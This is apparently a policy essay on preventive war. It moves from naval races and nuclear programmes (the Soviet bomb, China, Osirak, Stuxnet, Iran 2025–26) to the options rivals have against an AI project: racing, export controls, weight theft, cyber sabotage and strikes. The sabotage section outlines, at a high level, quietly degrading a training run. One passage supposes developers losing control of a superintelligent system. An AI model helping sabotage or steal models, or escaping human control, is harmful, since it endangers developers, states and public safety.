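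The ability to catch up explains more. When McKenna feared that Germany would have 17 ships, he could promise 20 British ones because Britain had the shipyards and tax revenue to build them. Building ships cost far less than fighting a war and allowed for the possibility that the alarm was false, which it was. Moltke believed that Germany could not match Russia's numbers or afford to keep up with its enemies. Japan was in a worse position because the United States made more than eight times as much steel.

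Being unable to catch up with a rival is far from enough to make a state attack. Germany was clearly losing the naval race by 1912 but did not attack Britain, presumably because it could still be safe with the second-largest fleet. Its leaders did not think Germany would be safe from a Russian army that could reach Berlin.

Both attackers also had a reason to act in a particular month: a crisis that others had begun in 1914, and a shrinking store of oil in 1941. A slow decline gave leaders a motive for years, and they acted on it when something else made it harmful to wait. Four famous cases can't show how often this happens.

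On this evidence, two countries that can both keep buying chips and building campuses are more likely to respond to a rival's alarming construction site by building more themselves, as Britain did in 1909, than to attack it, even if the alarm is false. An attack would become more likely if one of them came to believe that it could never catch up and that its safety depended on catching up. Export controls on chips could encourage that belief. They would not set a deadline like the one Japan faced as its navy burned through its oil, because a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has.

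## Attacks considered and made on unfinished nuclear programmes

Governments have been more willing to attack unfinished nuclear plants than unfinished warships. One more battleship shifts the balance at sea a little, but a first nuclear weapon can protect a state from invasion, and making one depends on a few large plants that bombers can hit. A bomb needs either plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium, or uranium that an enrichment plant has concentrated in uranium-235, the rare form that sustains the chain reaction. To judge how close a rival is to a bomb, analysts have to know which material it is making and how much it has. American analysts misjudged how much material the Soviet Union had and which material China was making.

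### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

In October 1946 American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) follows this forecast through three years of reports, in which it became more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the analysts called mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviets exploded their first bomb.

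The analysts had judged Soviet progress by the supply of uranium, which they thought they could measure. Prewar surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, the Americans and British had taken control of most ore elsewhere, and export controls kept out the equipment for processing it. Meanwhile an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was sending the Soviets 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, around a hundred times what the United States produced. The only plausible use for calcium that pure was making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. The analysts saw the reports but concluded in June 1947 that the Soviets couldn't have enough ore for a programme of that size. In fact Soviet miners were digging poorer but usable ore in the Urals. An analyst who infers China's progress in AI from its legal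 chip imports could make the same mistake.

An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up traces of the explosion on 3 September. The CIA's director told Congress that his analysts had been wrong by only a few months, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. He was counting from the earliest date they had given, not the one they had considered most probable, which was wrong by almost four years.

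Until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, only the United States had one, and officials in Washington expected the monopoly to end. Some officers argued, as the theory of preventive war would predict, for striking a rival before it could attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) quotes a report on the bombing of Japan, written largely by General Orvil Anderson, according to which an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force meant to destroy the United States. By that reasoning, destroying the force first would be self-defence. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini wanted the armed forces to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff marked the paragraphs proposing this as a political decision for President Truman, and did not argue against them.

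Truman was not persuaded. "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," he wrote in his memoirs. When Anderson recommended a preventive war in a 1950 interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post. A later paper for the Department of Defense's *Historical Trends on Preemption* gives several reasons for American restraint, the first being a moral aversion to starting wars. That aversion probably mattered, but the United States also had no way to win a short war, even while it was the only country with the bomb. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and might strengthen the population's will to fight. Planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe.

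According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger in these years than many scholars have thought. This is compatible with Truman's refusal, since the people who felt the impulse most strongly lacked the authority to act on it.

Eisenhower's government also decided against attacking, although it foresaw the danger. In December 1954 the National Security Council (1954) received a draft policy which forecast that within about five years the Soviets would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States. The draft said that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, but ruled out starting such action because neither the United States nor its main allies would accept it.

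### China, 1961 to 1964

President Kennedy was tempted to attack China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb. One of his advisers recalled that he thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Another official heard him wonder aloud whether an anonymous aircraft could "take out the Chinese facilities", since there were only a couple of them. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, use declassified papers to show that his administration seriously studied the idea. The CIA had Taiwanese pilots fly U-2 spy planes over the sites, satellites photographed the sites, and the Pentagon listed ways to attack them, from sabotage and blockade to a small nuclear weapon.

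The photographs were good, but the analysts expected China to use plutonium in its first bomb because every other nuclear power had. They mistook a plant at Baotou that made uranium products for a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French one. China's actual plutonium reactor, at Jiuquan, was years from running. They correctly identified an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, but judged that the building had room for only about 1,800 of the 4,000 stages needed to make bomb-grade uranium. The plant was producing bomb-grade uranium by mid-January 1964. Taiwan's intelligence services had believed that it was active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken them seriously.

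Because of these errors, the analysts did not expect a Chinese test in August 1964 or at any time before 1965. New satellite pictures that August showed a tower and instrument sites at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and the analysts concluded that China could be ready to test there within two months. But they reasoned that Baotou could not have made enough plutonium before 1965. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought that nobody would put up such a tower without planning to use it soon. He had also read agents' reports that China's premier had told the president of Mali to expect a test in October.

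On 15 October the CIA's scientists withdrew their argument about plutonium and predicted a test within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. American aircraft collected debris, which showed that the bomb had used uranium.

The forecast was only a few months out, which was better than in 1949. The mistake about the material would have mattered much more to anyone planning a raid. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner who studied the options in spring 1964, thought that saboteurs from Taiwan might be able to destroy Baotou but that hitting several sites at once would be far harder. He believed that Lanzhou was incomplete and might never be finished. A raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, the source of the first bomb's uranium, untouched.

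Johnson did not know this when he advised against an attack. He expected an attack to delay China's programme by four or five years at most, and thought China would then rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences. The United States might not have found every site. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and an unprovoked attack could bring heavy criticism at home and abroad. The main advantage he saw was that India and perhaps Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious, so a successful attack would be worth less than Kennedy had assumed.

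Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had hoped that the Soviet Union would join an attack on China's nuclear programme or at least consent to one, because this would make Chinese retaliation less likely. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest when Bundy raised the idea in May 1963 or again in September 1964. By then Lyndon Johnson was president and was running for election as the candidate of peace. On 15 September 1964 his advisers decided it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack it without provocation, and he agreed the same day. Burr and Richelson can't say how much the election mattered. The Soviets later changed their minds about the danger and, according to Fuhrmann, seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969, when China already had the weapons.

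### Two false alarms

The surprise of 1949 made American analysts readier to expect the worst, and they later overestimated how many missiles the Soviets would soon have. The National Security Council's 1954 draft had put the first operational Soviet intercontinental missiles in about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The Soviets successfully tested one in August 1957 and used the same rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. An emergency estimate then described their missile programme as an extremely high priority and perhaps a crash effort, according to a history by the CIA (1975). By 1959 the official forecast was 35 missiles on launchers in mid-1960 and 140 to 200 in mid-1961. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap, and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

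The first successful spy satellite flew that August. As pictures accumulated, the analysts cut their estimate of the Soviet force, and by September 1961 they put it at between 10 and 25 launchers. Air force intelligence dissented in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), claiming that the Soviets already had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963. It reasoned that a missile that had worked so early and so well must have gone into service in large numbers. But the Soviets deployed that missile on only four launchers, all at one site, according to a 1963 estimate also published by the Office of the Historian. They mostly waited for a better design, and even in October 1963 they had no more than 120 launchers in service at their missile complexes.

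The analysts first underestimated how soon the Soviets could build a missile, then overestimated how many they would build. The United States responded to the supposed missile gap by building more missiles, as Britain had built more battleships in 1909, and did not attack the Soviet launch sites. Kennedy's government kept adding missiles even after satellites showed that the United States had more than the Soviets.

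The 2003 invasion of Iraq followed a false alarm about a nuclear programme. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb before 2010. Part of the evidence was a shipment of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for artillery rockets. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, returned to Iraq that November and reported in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived programme. The invasion began two weeks later. American investigators who then searched the country concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

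The agencies had some excuse, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger than Western governments had suspected. In 2002, analysts therefore treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment. The earlier programme was partly a consequence of the 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor.

### Osirak

Five attacks, or series of attacks, stand out since 1980, and the sites that they hit were at very different stages.

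| Target | Stage it had reached | Estimated delay | The target's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, June 1981 | Nearly finished, not yet running | Disputed | Began a secret weapons programme using enriched uranium |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, September 2007 | Nearly finished, not yet running | No known attempt to rebuild | Bulldozed the site and did not retaliate |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | Running and still growing | From almost none to two years | Replaced the machines and expanded |
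| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Running, with uranium close to weapons grade | From a few months to two years | Fired missiles and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Iranian nuclear sites, from February 2026 | Main plants already wrecked, uranium missing from view | No reliable public figure | Refused to resume regular inspections under threat |

France had supplied Iraq's Osirak reactor for research, and the IAEA inspected it, but Israel didn't trust either safeguard. The thesis *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* describes how Israel tried to slow the project through diplomacy while its air force planned a raid. Iranian jets had already bombed the reactor in September 1980, during the war that Iraq had just started, but did little damage. Israeli bombers destroyed it on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israeli leaders had expected the reactor to start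 within months, and bombing it after that might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The start-up date therefore gave them a deadline, as falling oil stocks had given Japan in 1941. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have made several bombs and brought about another Holocaust.

*Revisiting Osirak*, by Braut-Hegghammer, uses new Iraqi sources to show that the raid set off a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist, from arrest to run it. Without a reactor, the scientists had to enrich uranium, which was harder and took longer. They wasted a great deal of effort, yet by 1991 Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from about 400 people before the raid to 7,000. His figures need some caution,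 because he wrongly told Americans before the 2003 invasion that Iraq was close to a bomb. Supporters of preventive attack have nonetheless cited the raid ever since, and one, quoted on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, wrongly credits it with ending Saddam's nuclear ambitions for ever.

Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear programme significantly. The reactor was badly suited to producing plutonium, and inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed Iraq diverting plutonium before it had enough for a weapon. The attack may also have made Saddam more determined to build one.

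The best defence of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is that it delayed an Iraqi bomb, even though the programme grew afterwards. Saddam was fighting a long war with Iran and might well have decided to build a bomb in the 1980s anyway. The raid closed off the plutonium route, and the alternative was so slow that he still had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition could then drive him out without facing nuclear threats, and inspectors dismantled what its bombers had missed. On this argument, the raid only had to hold off an Iraqi bomb for nine or ten years, and it did. Braut-Hegghammer's own finding that Iraq had to take a slower route partly supports this.

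Whether Israel's 1981 raid helped depends on what Saddam would have done with a working reactor. The raid probably delayed him if he would have started a weapons programme anyway, but if he would have left the reactor under inspection, it created the danger it was supposed to remove. The Iraqi sources are good evidence that no weapons programme existed in 1981, but they can't show what he would have decided in 1985. The evidence is clearer that the raid made Iraq harder to monitor. In 1981 its most worrying site was a reactor where many foreigners worked, whereas in 1991 American bombers missed some plants because the Americans didn't know they existed. Iraq lost its programme because it invaded Kuwait and had to accept inspections after its defeat, which Israel could not have counted on when it attacked.

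### Al-Kibar and Stuxnet

The strike on al-Kibar looks more like a success. North Korea was helping Syria to build a reactor in the eastern desert, and in 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared "severe blowback" from bombing a country without warning or a public justification. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but much less confident that it was part of a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting the plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor that September. It then kept officially silent for more than a decade, so President Assad could deny that he had lost a reactor, which left him with nothing to avenge. Few leaders condemned the attack. Syria never rebuilt the reactor, but the strike was not the only reason, because the civil war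 that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding nearly impossible.

Stuxnet was malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it. It infected the industrial controllers at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges so that some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around that time. They were unreliable even without sabotage, so outsiders cannot say exactly how many Stuxnet broke. American officials spoke of a delay of one or two years. Sceptics point out that Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout, and that the engineers may have learned to run the plant better. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, but American officials blamed Iranian hackers for large attacks on Saudi Aramco and American banks in 2012.

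### Iran, 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had not built a bomb, but it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade*, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the known enrichment plants.

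President Trump said that the strikes had obliterated the programme. A leaked early Pentagon assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon soon afterwards said one to two years. Both figures depend on what happened to the uranium, and the outside world knows less about that than it did before the bombing. Inspectors had previously visited Iranian facilities almost every day. Since June 2025 they have had no access to the bombed sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They can't say where the 440.9 kilograms are, or what has happened to another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium.

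Iran has also told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Grossi said in June 2026 that most people thought the highly enriched uranium was still near that plant, but that impression is less reliable than the daily inspections of early 2025.

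Iran's cooperation with the IAEA ended in stages. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت درباره برنامه* (2026), which contains the text of the agency's latest report, gives the dates. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. The United Nations then restored its sanctions on Iran, and on 20 November Iran declared the agreement void.

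The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Intense fighting wound down in April, but talks on limiting the nuclear programme never started. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Inspectors visited only one important site that month, the Bushehr power station. The agency's report of 13 November shows that nobody can rule out that Iran is building a bomb, though it doesn't show that Iran is doing so. The State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American intelligence also has serious gaps.

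Iran says it won't discuss a return to normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb it again. It also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors as legal cover, and both wars did follow critical findings by the IAEA. Though this is a convenient excuse, inspections do pose a real problem for Iran, because attackers could use the inspectors' reports to choose targets. In Bas and Coe's model, only a state close to building a bomb has a reason to refuse inspections. After two wars, Iran would have a reason even if it were far from a bomb, so outsiders can no longer infer much about its progress from a refusal.

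### Which programmes attract attacks

These famous cases could mislead, because historians write more about raids than about programmes that nobody thought of bombing. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to correct for this in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and compared these with the years in which a possible attacker left a nuclear programme alone. The attacks include the Allied raids on a Norwegian heavy-water plant that supplied Germany's wartime research, and Iraq's repeated bombing of the half-built power station at Bushehr in the 1980s.

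States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, another state's nuclear programme if they had fought that state before, if it was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably matters, but the size of its effect is quite uncertain. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same coefficient. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test whether the result depends on which cases are counted.

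Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that fear of retaliation or of international condemnation deters attackers. The histories of individual decisions seem to contradict this. Robert Johnson worried about both in 1964. Indian leaders who planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s held back partly because they expected the world to condemn them, and the Americans decided against bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because it could have started a major war. With so few attacks to study, a statistical test could easily miss an effect that was strong in a handful of cases. The finding is better evidence that frightened governments will risk retaliation and condemnation than that they don't care about either.

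The study stops in 2000, but the later attacks on Syria and Iran fit its findings. Israel had fought Syria in several wars, and both Syria and Iran were autocratic and hostile. China also meets all three conditions as a potential American target, because the two countries fought in Korea, China is autocratic, and their foreign policies clash. But China also met them in 1964, when the United States chose not to attack, and it now has a large nuclear arsenal. Fuhrmann's survey includes several states that considered striking a nuclear-armed rival's nuclear facilities. Only Iraq tried, during the 1991 war, and the missiles it fired at Israel's Dimona reactor missed.

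### How reactors differ from data centres

One raid can delay a nuclear programme that depends on a single site, as Iraq's and Syria's did. Fuhrmann counted six Iranian facilities in 2012 that an attacker would probably have had to destroy. A large AI developer rents or owns several campuses, and if it loses one, it can move the most important work to another and drop something less urgent. The chips are also ordinary commercial products, unlike a reactor core, though replacing a gigawatt's worth would take time.

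Because the physics of the bomb is well known, inspectors who have weighed Iran's uranium and measured its enrichment can estimate how many bombs it would make. No one can estimate an AI project's dangerous capabilities from its number of chips in the same way. A first nuclear test scatters debris that aircraft can collect, so the Soviet and Chinese tests could not stay secret. An AI laboratory could reach an equally important result without anything leaving the building.

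Uranium enriched to 60% has hardly any civilian use, so it is strong evidence that a government wants the option to build nuclear weapons. The purpose of a reactor can be harder to judge. Iraq's Osirak was legally a research reactor, and analysts still disagree about what Iraq meant to do with it in 1981. Iran's Bushehr was a power station. A data centre's purpose is even harder to judge, because most of its work may be serving customers and its owner may not yet know whether the next model will have military value.

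Nuclear analysts had some of the same problems that AI analysts have now. They counted the inputs they could measure, and assumed a rival would need as much as their own country had needed and would follow the same technical route. Even a successful raid left the scientists alive, and usually knowing more than when they started. Stolen or hidden material is a bigger problem with AI, because a given quantity of uranium can be in only one place. Before June 2025 the IAEA could account for Iran's most enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram. A developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours and leave the original files in place for an inspector to count.

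## What a rival could do about an AI project in progress

No state is known to have attacked an AI project to keep a rival from gaining a future capability, so analysts have had to reason from the theory of preventive war and from the nuclear cases. They first have to ask whether a government would attack a rival's project at all, when it could instead speed up its own, withhold chips or steal the result.

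### Whether AI gives states a reason to attack

Burdette and Demelash examined this in a working paper, and RAND later published a revised version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in the RAND version:

- the expected shift in the balance of power, including how fast it comes and how long it lasts
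- how well the different kinds of preventive action would work
- what they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, counting heavy demands from a stronger rival as well as war

Leaders face the most pressure to attack if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, and that whoever gets it first will stay ahead. The pressure is weaker if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because a state that is behind has time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, since convincing a leader that AI is immensely powerful may also convince that leader that a rival's project is worth bombing.

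For the United States and China in late 2026, the variables mostly favour restraint. American models are only months ahead, both countries have several large sites, and both have nuclear weapons. They are rivals, but CNAS notes that their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. The first variable could change quickly because it depends on what leaders expect.

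After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The two versions of the paper differ in a small but important way, since the working paper's abstract makes this comparison about preventive war and the RAND abstract makes it about preventive attacks. Both abstracts describe only war as unlikely. A cyberattack or a single act of sabotage need not lead to war, so the finding is much less reassuring about those.

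A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might have new and cheaper ways to attack. A state that was behind would have more to fear, but it would be striking a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. This difference may explain the result about monopolies. If so, the most likely attacker is the leader in AI, and its target would be the second-place country's unfinished project.

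A government might also fear the AI itself. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. If American developers lost control of such a system, it could disempower China as well as the United States, which Beijing would see as no better than American dominance. Promises by the United States about how it would use the system would not remove that fear.

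### Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence would survive

James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, disputes the size of the power shift. He argues that AGI would not let a state destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or build a perfect defence against them.

To see why the first task is so hard, suppose the enemy has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independent of the others. The attacker would destroy all 300 only about 5% of the time, and on average three would survive. Even with a 99.9% chance for each launcher, at least one would survive about a quarter of the time.

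The weak point in this arithmetic is its assumption that launchers would be disabled independently. An AI that found one flaw in a command system shared by every launcher might disable them together, which is roughly what believers in a decisive advantage have in mind. Fearon replies that the defender has many countermeasures, such as decoys, random changes of routine, computers with no outside connection and other means of delivering a weapon. The attacker would also have to trust a plan it could never test in real conditions. He concludes that even a state with enormous economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI could help small groups make weapons of mass destruction or undermine a society from within.

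Secure nuclear weapons are a strong argument against panic in Washington or Beijing, because they make the expected power shift less deadly for the state that falls behind and make attacking much riskier. The argument is weaker for a state that has no such weapons, or for one that fears losing its markets and political independence rather than being invaded.

Leaders may also disagree with Fearon. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that fear of a disarming strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were not technically feasible. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns in the same collection that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

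### Five responses compared

A government that is alarmed by a rival's AI project but unwilling to start a war still has many options. The delays in this table are rough estimates, and the figures for sabotage and strikes draw on attacks against other kinds of target.

| Response | Stage it affects | Delay to the rival | Deniable? | What it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building faster | None | None | No need | A faster rival that takes less care |
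| Export controls | Chips | Two or three years of chip supply, but probably less than a year in models | No | Smuggling, domestic chips, counter-embargoes |
| Theft and copying | The finished model or its design | None, though the thief catches up | Often | Tighter security, theft in return |
| Cyber sabotage | Mainly training | Days to months, perhaps more | Often, at first | Quiet retaliation, closed networks |
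| Strikes | Buildings, chips and power | Over a year at the site, much less for a developer with spare campuses | Hardly | War |

### Building faster

Companies are already racing for commercial reasons. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the biggest American technology companies' spending on computing clusters in 2026 at some $670 billion, about 2% of US GDP.

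Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, ask when two governments would push this pace further. Each country in their model chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B from adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers. Each country prefers to accelerate, whatever the other does, if

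(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side is the average gain from accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. With a cost of 10, one country's average payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to the baseline | 60 | 34 |
| Country accelerates | 66 | 50 |

Both countries accelerate and get 50, although each would get 60 if both held back. If the loss were 20 instead, a country that accelerated alone would get 56, so neither would want to accelerate if it expected the other to hold back. But a country that expected its rival to accelerate would still accelerate too, because it would get 40 rather than 24. A shared fear of disaster therefore doesn't stop a race unless each country can trust the other to hold back.

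Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives. Let p be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round, C a country's interim return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If the countries fix their pace in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

With the numbers in the table, the second bracket equals 6. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, restraint has to yield only about 0.3 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 6 more. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close. Restraint may be hard to sustain even earlier, because a developer that moves faster will usually have better products to sell, which would make F larger than C.

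Countries can do better if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does. When AGI is distant enough, this threat works as long as mutual restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual acceleration. But each side has to be able to see the other cheat. Satellites would show a rival's new buildings but not whether it had cut short its safety tests.

In Kreps and colleagues, contributors disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the risk of miscalculation is greatest during a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Brundage thinks the pace itself is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends heavily on transparency, but a race gives each side good reasons to keep secrets. A faster race would also leave less time to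 discover that an alarm was false.

An advantage of racing is that it doesn't involve attacking anyone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND game theory study, finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of the technology.

### Export controls on chips

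Export controls act on the first stage of a project. The United States banned sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800, a version with slower connections between chips, for Chinese customers, and the United States banned sales of that too in October 2023. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

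The controls seem to have greatly limited the number of chips in China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. If so, withholding them in 2026 would deprive China of at least two years of supply. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so three million would roughly double the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese firms already had.

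The effect on China's best models looks much smaller. Huawei's Horinger campus has about a fourteenth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest site. Training compute has grown three- to fourfold a year, so a gap of that size equals about two years of growth. Yet Dario Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers would have caught up without the controls, the controls have delayed them by no more than that lead. The gap in models is narrower than the gap in chips partly because a training run needs only a small share of a country's chips and because Chinese firms can rent computing abroad.

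Export controls may mainly limit how many copies of a model China can run. They can also cover the equipment used to make chips. Hoover Institution (2026) lists advanced chip factories and lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, among measures of national strength in AI. A country without those machines can't easily replace the chips it is unable to buy, though the full effect will take years to become clear.

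American experts have not settled on a policy. CNAS (2025) called the restrictive approach "compute containment" and proposed combining American leadership in computing with AI diplomacy. More than a year later, CNAS (2026) still described a debate over whether and how to restrict Chinese access to the best chips.

A government can't deny imposing an export control, because it has to publish the rule so that companies can obey it. The target can therefore respond with controls of its own. In October 2025, soon after the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Both governments then suspended their new measures for a year. China has also put more effort into developing its own chips.

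### Theft and copying

Stealing a project's work doesn't slow the project, but it can remove the reason for slowing it by letting the thief catch up. The first Soviet atomic bomb closely followed the American design used at Nagasaki, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed to Moscow. A finished AI model is even more useful to a thief than a bomb design, because the thief needs chips to run it but no factory to turn it into a working product. The files for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, take up about 0.7 terabytes and would fit on an ordinary external drive.

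Stealing the methods can be almost as useful. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and computing systems over about a year. Competitors also hire one another's staff, and the Hoover paper puts the number of elite AI engineers only in the hundreds. A developer can also copy some of a rival model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the rival model's answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. A company that sells access to its model can't easily prevent it.

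Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS report, thinks China's record of taking American technology would justify stealing Chinese AGI. He also points out that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been set up to collect technological secrets, so a government that wanted this option in 2030 would have to start preparing well before then.

In RAND's model of the race, theft makes coming second less bad. If it raised B from 20 to 60 in the worked example, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, less than the cost of 10, and both countries could keep to the baseline. Poor security might therefore discourage racing, though it would also give criminals and terrorists a better chance of getting the model. But a state that discovered the theft, and had just lost a monopoly on AGI, might be tempted to destroy the thief's data centres before the thief could make much use of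 the model. Burdette and Demelash consider a similar kind of attack the most likely.

### Cyber sabotage

Sabotage is a way to spoil a rival's work without an open attack. The saboteur could interfere with the software, data or equipment that a training run depends on, through a network or with an insider's help. The time gained depends mainly on when the developer notices. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so if an attack simply stops the run, they lose the work since the last copy, plus the time needed for repairs. An attack that quietly makes the model worse could waste all the training done between the attack and its discovery. Few training runs last longer than nine months, which limits the damage to any one of them.

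Sabotage may be less powerful than its supporters hope. Stuxnet, the best-known precedent, delayed Iran's enrichment by anywhere from almost no time to two years, and outsiders still can't tell how long. An attacker would know even less about a model in training. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in the autumn of 2026 before resuming, which suggests that a large developer can withstand a short interruption.

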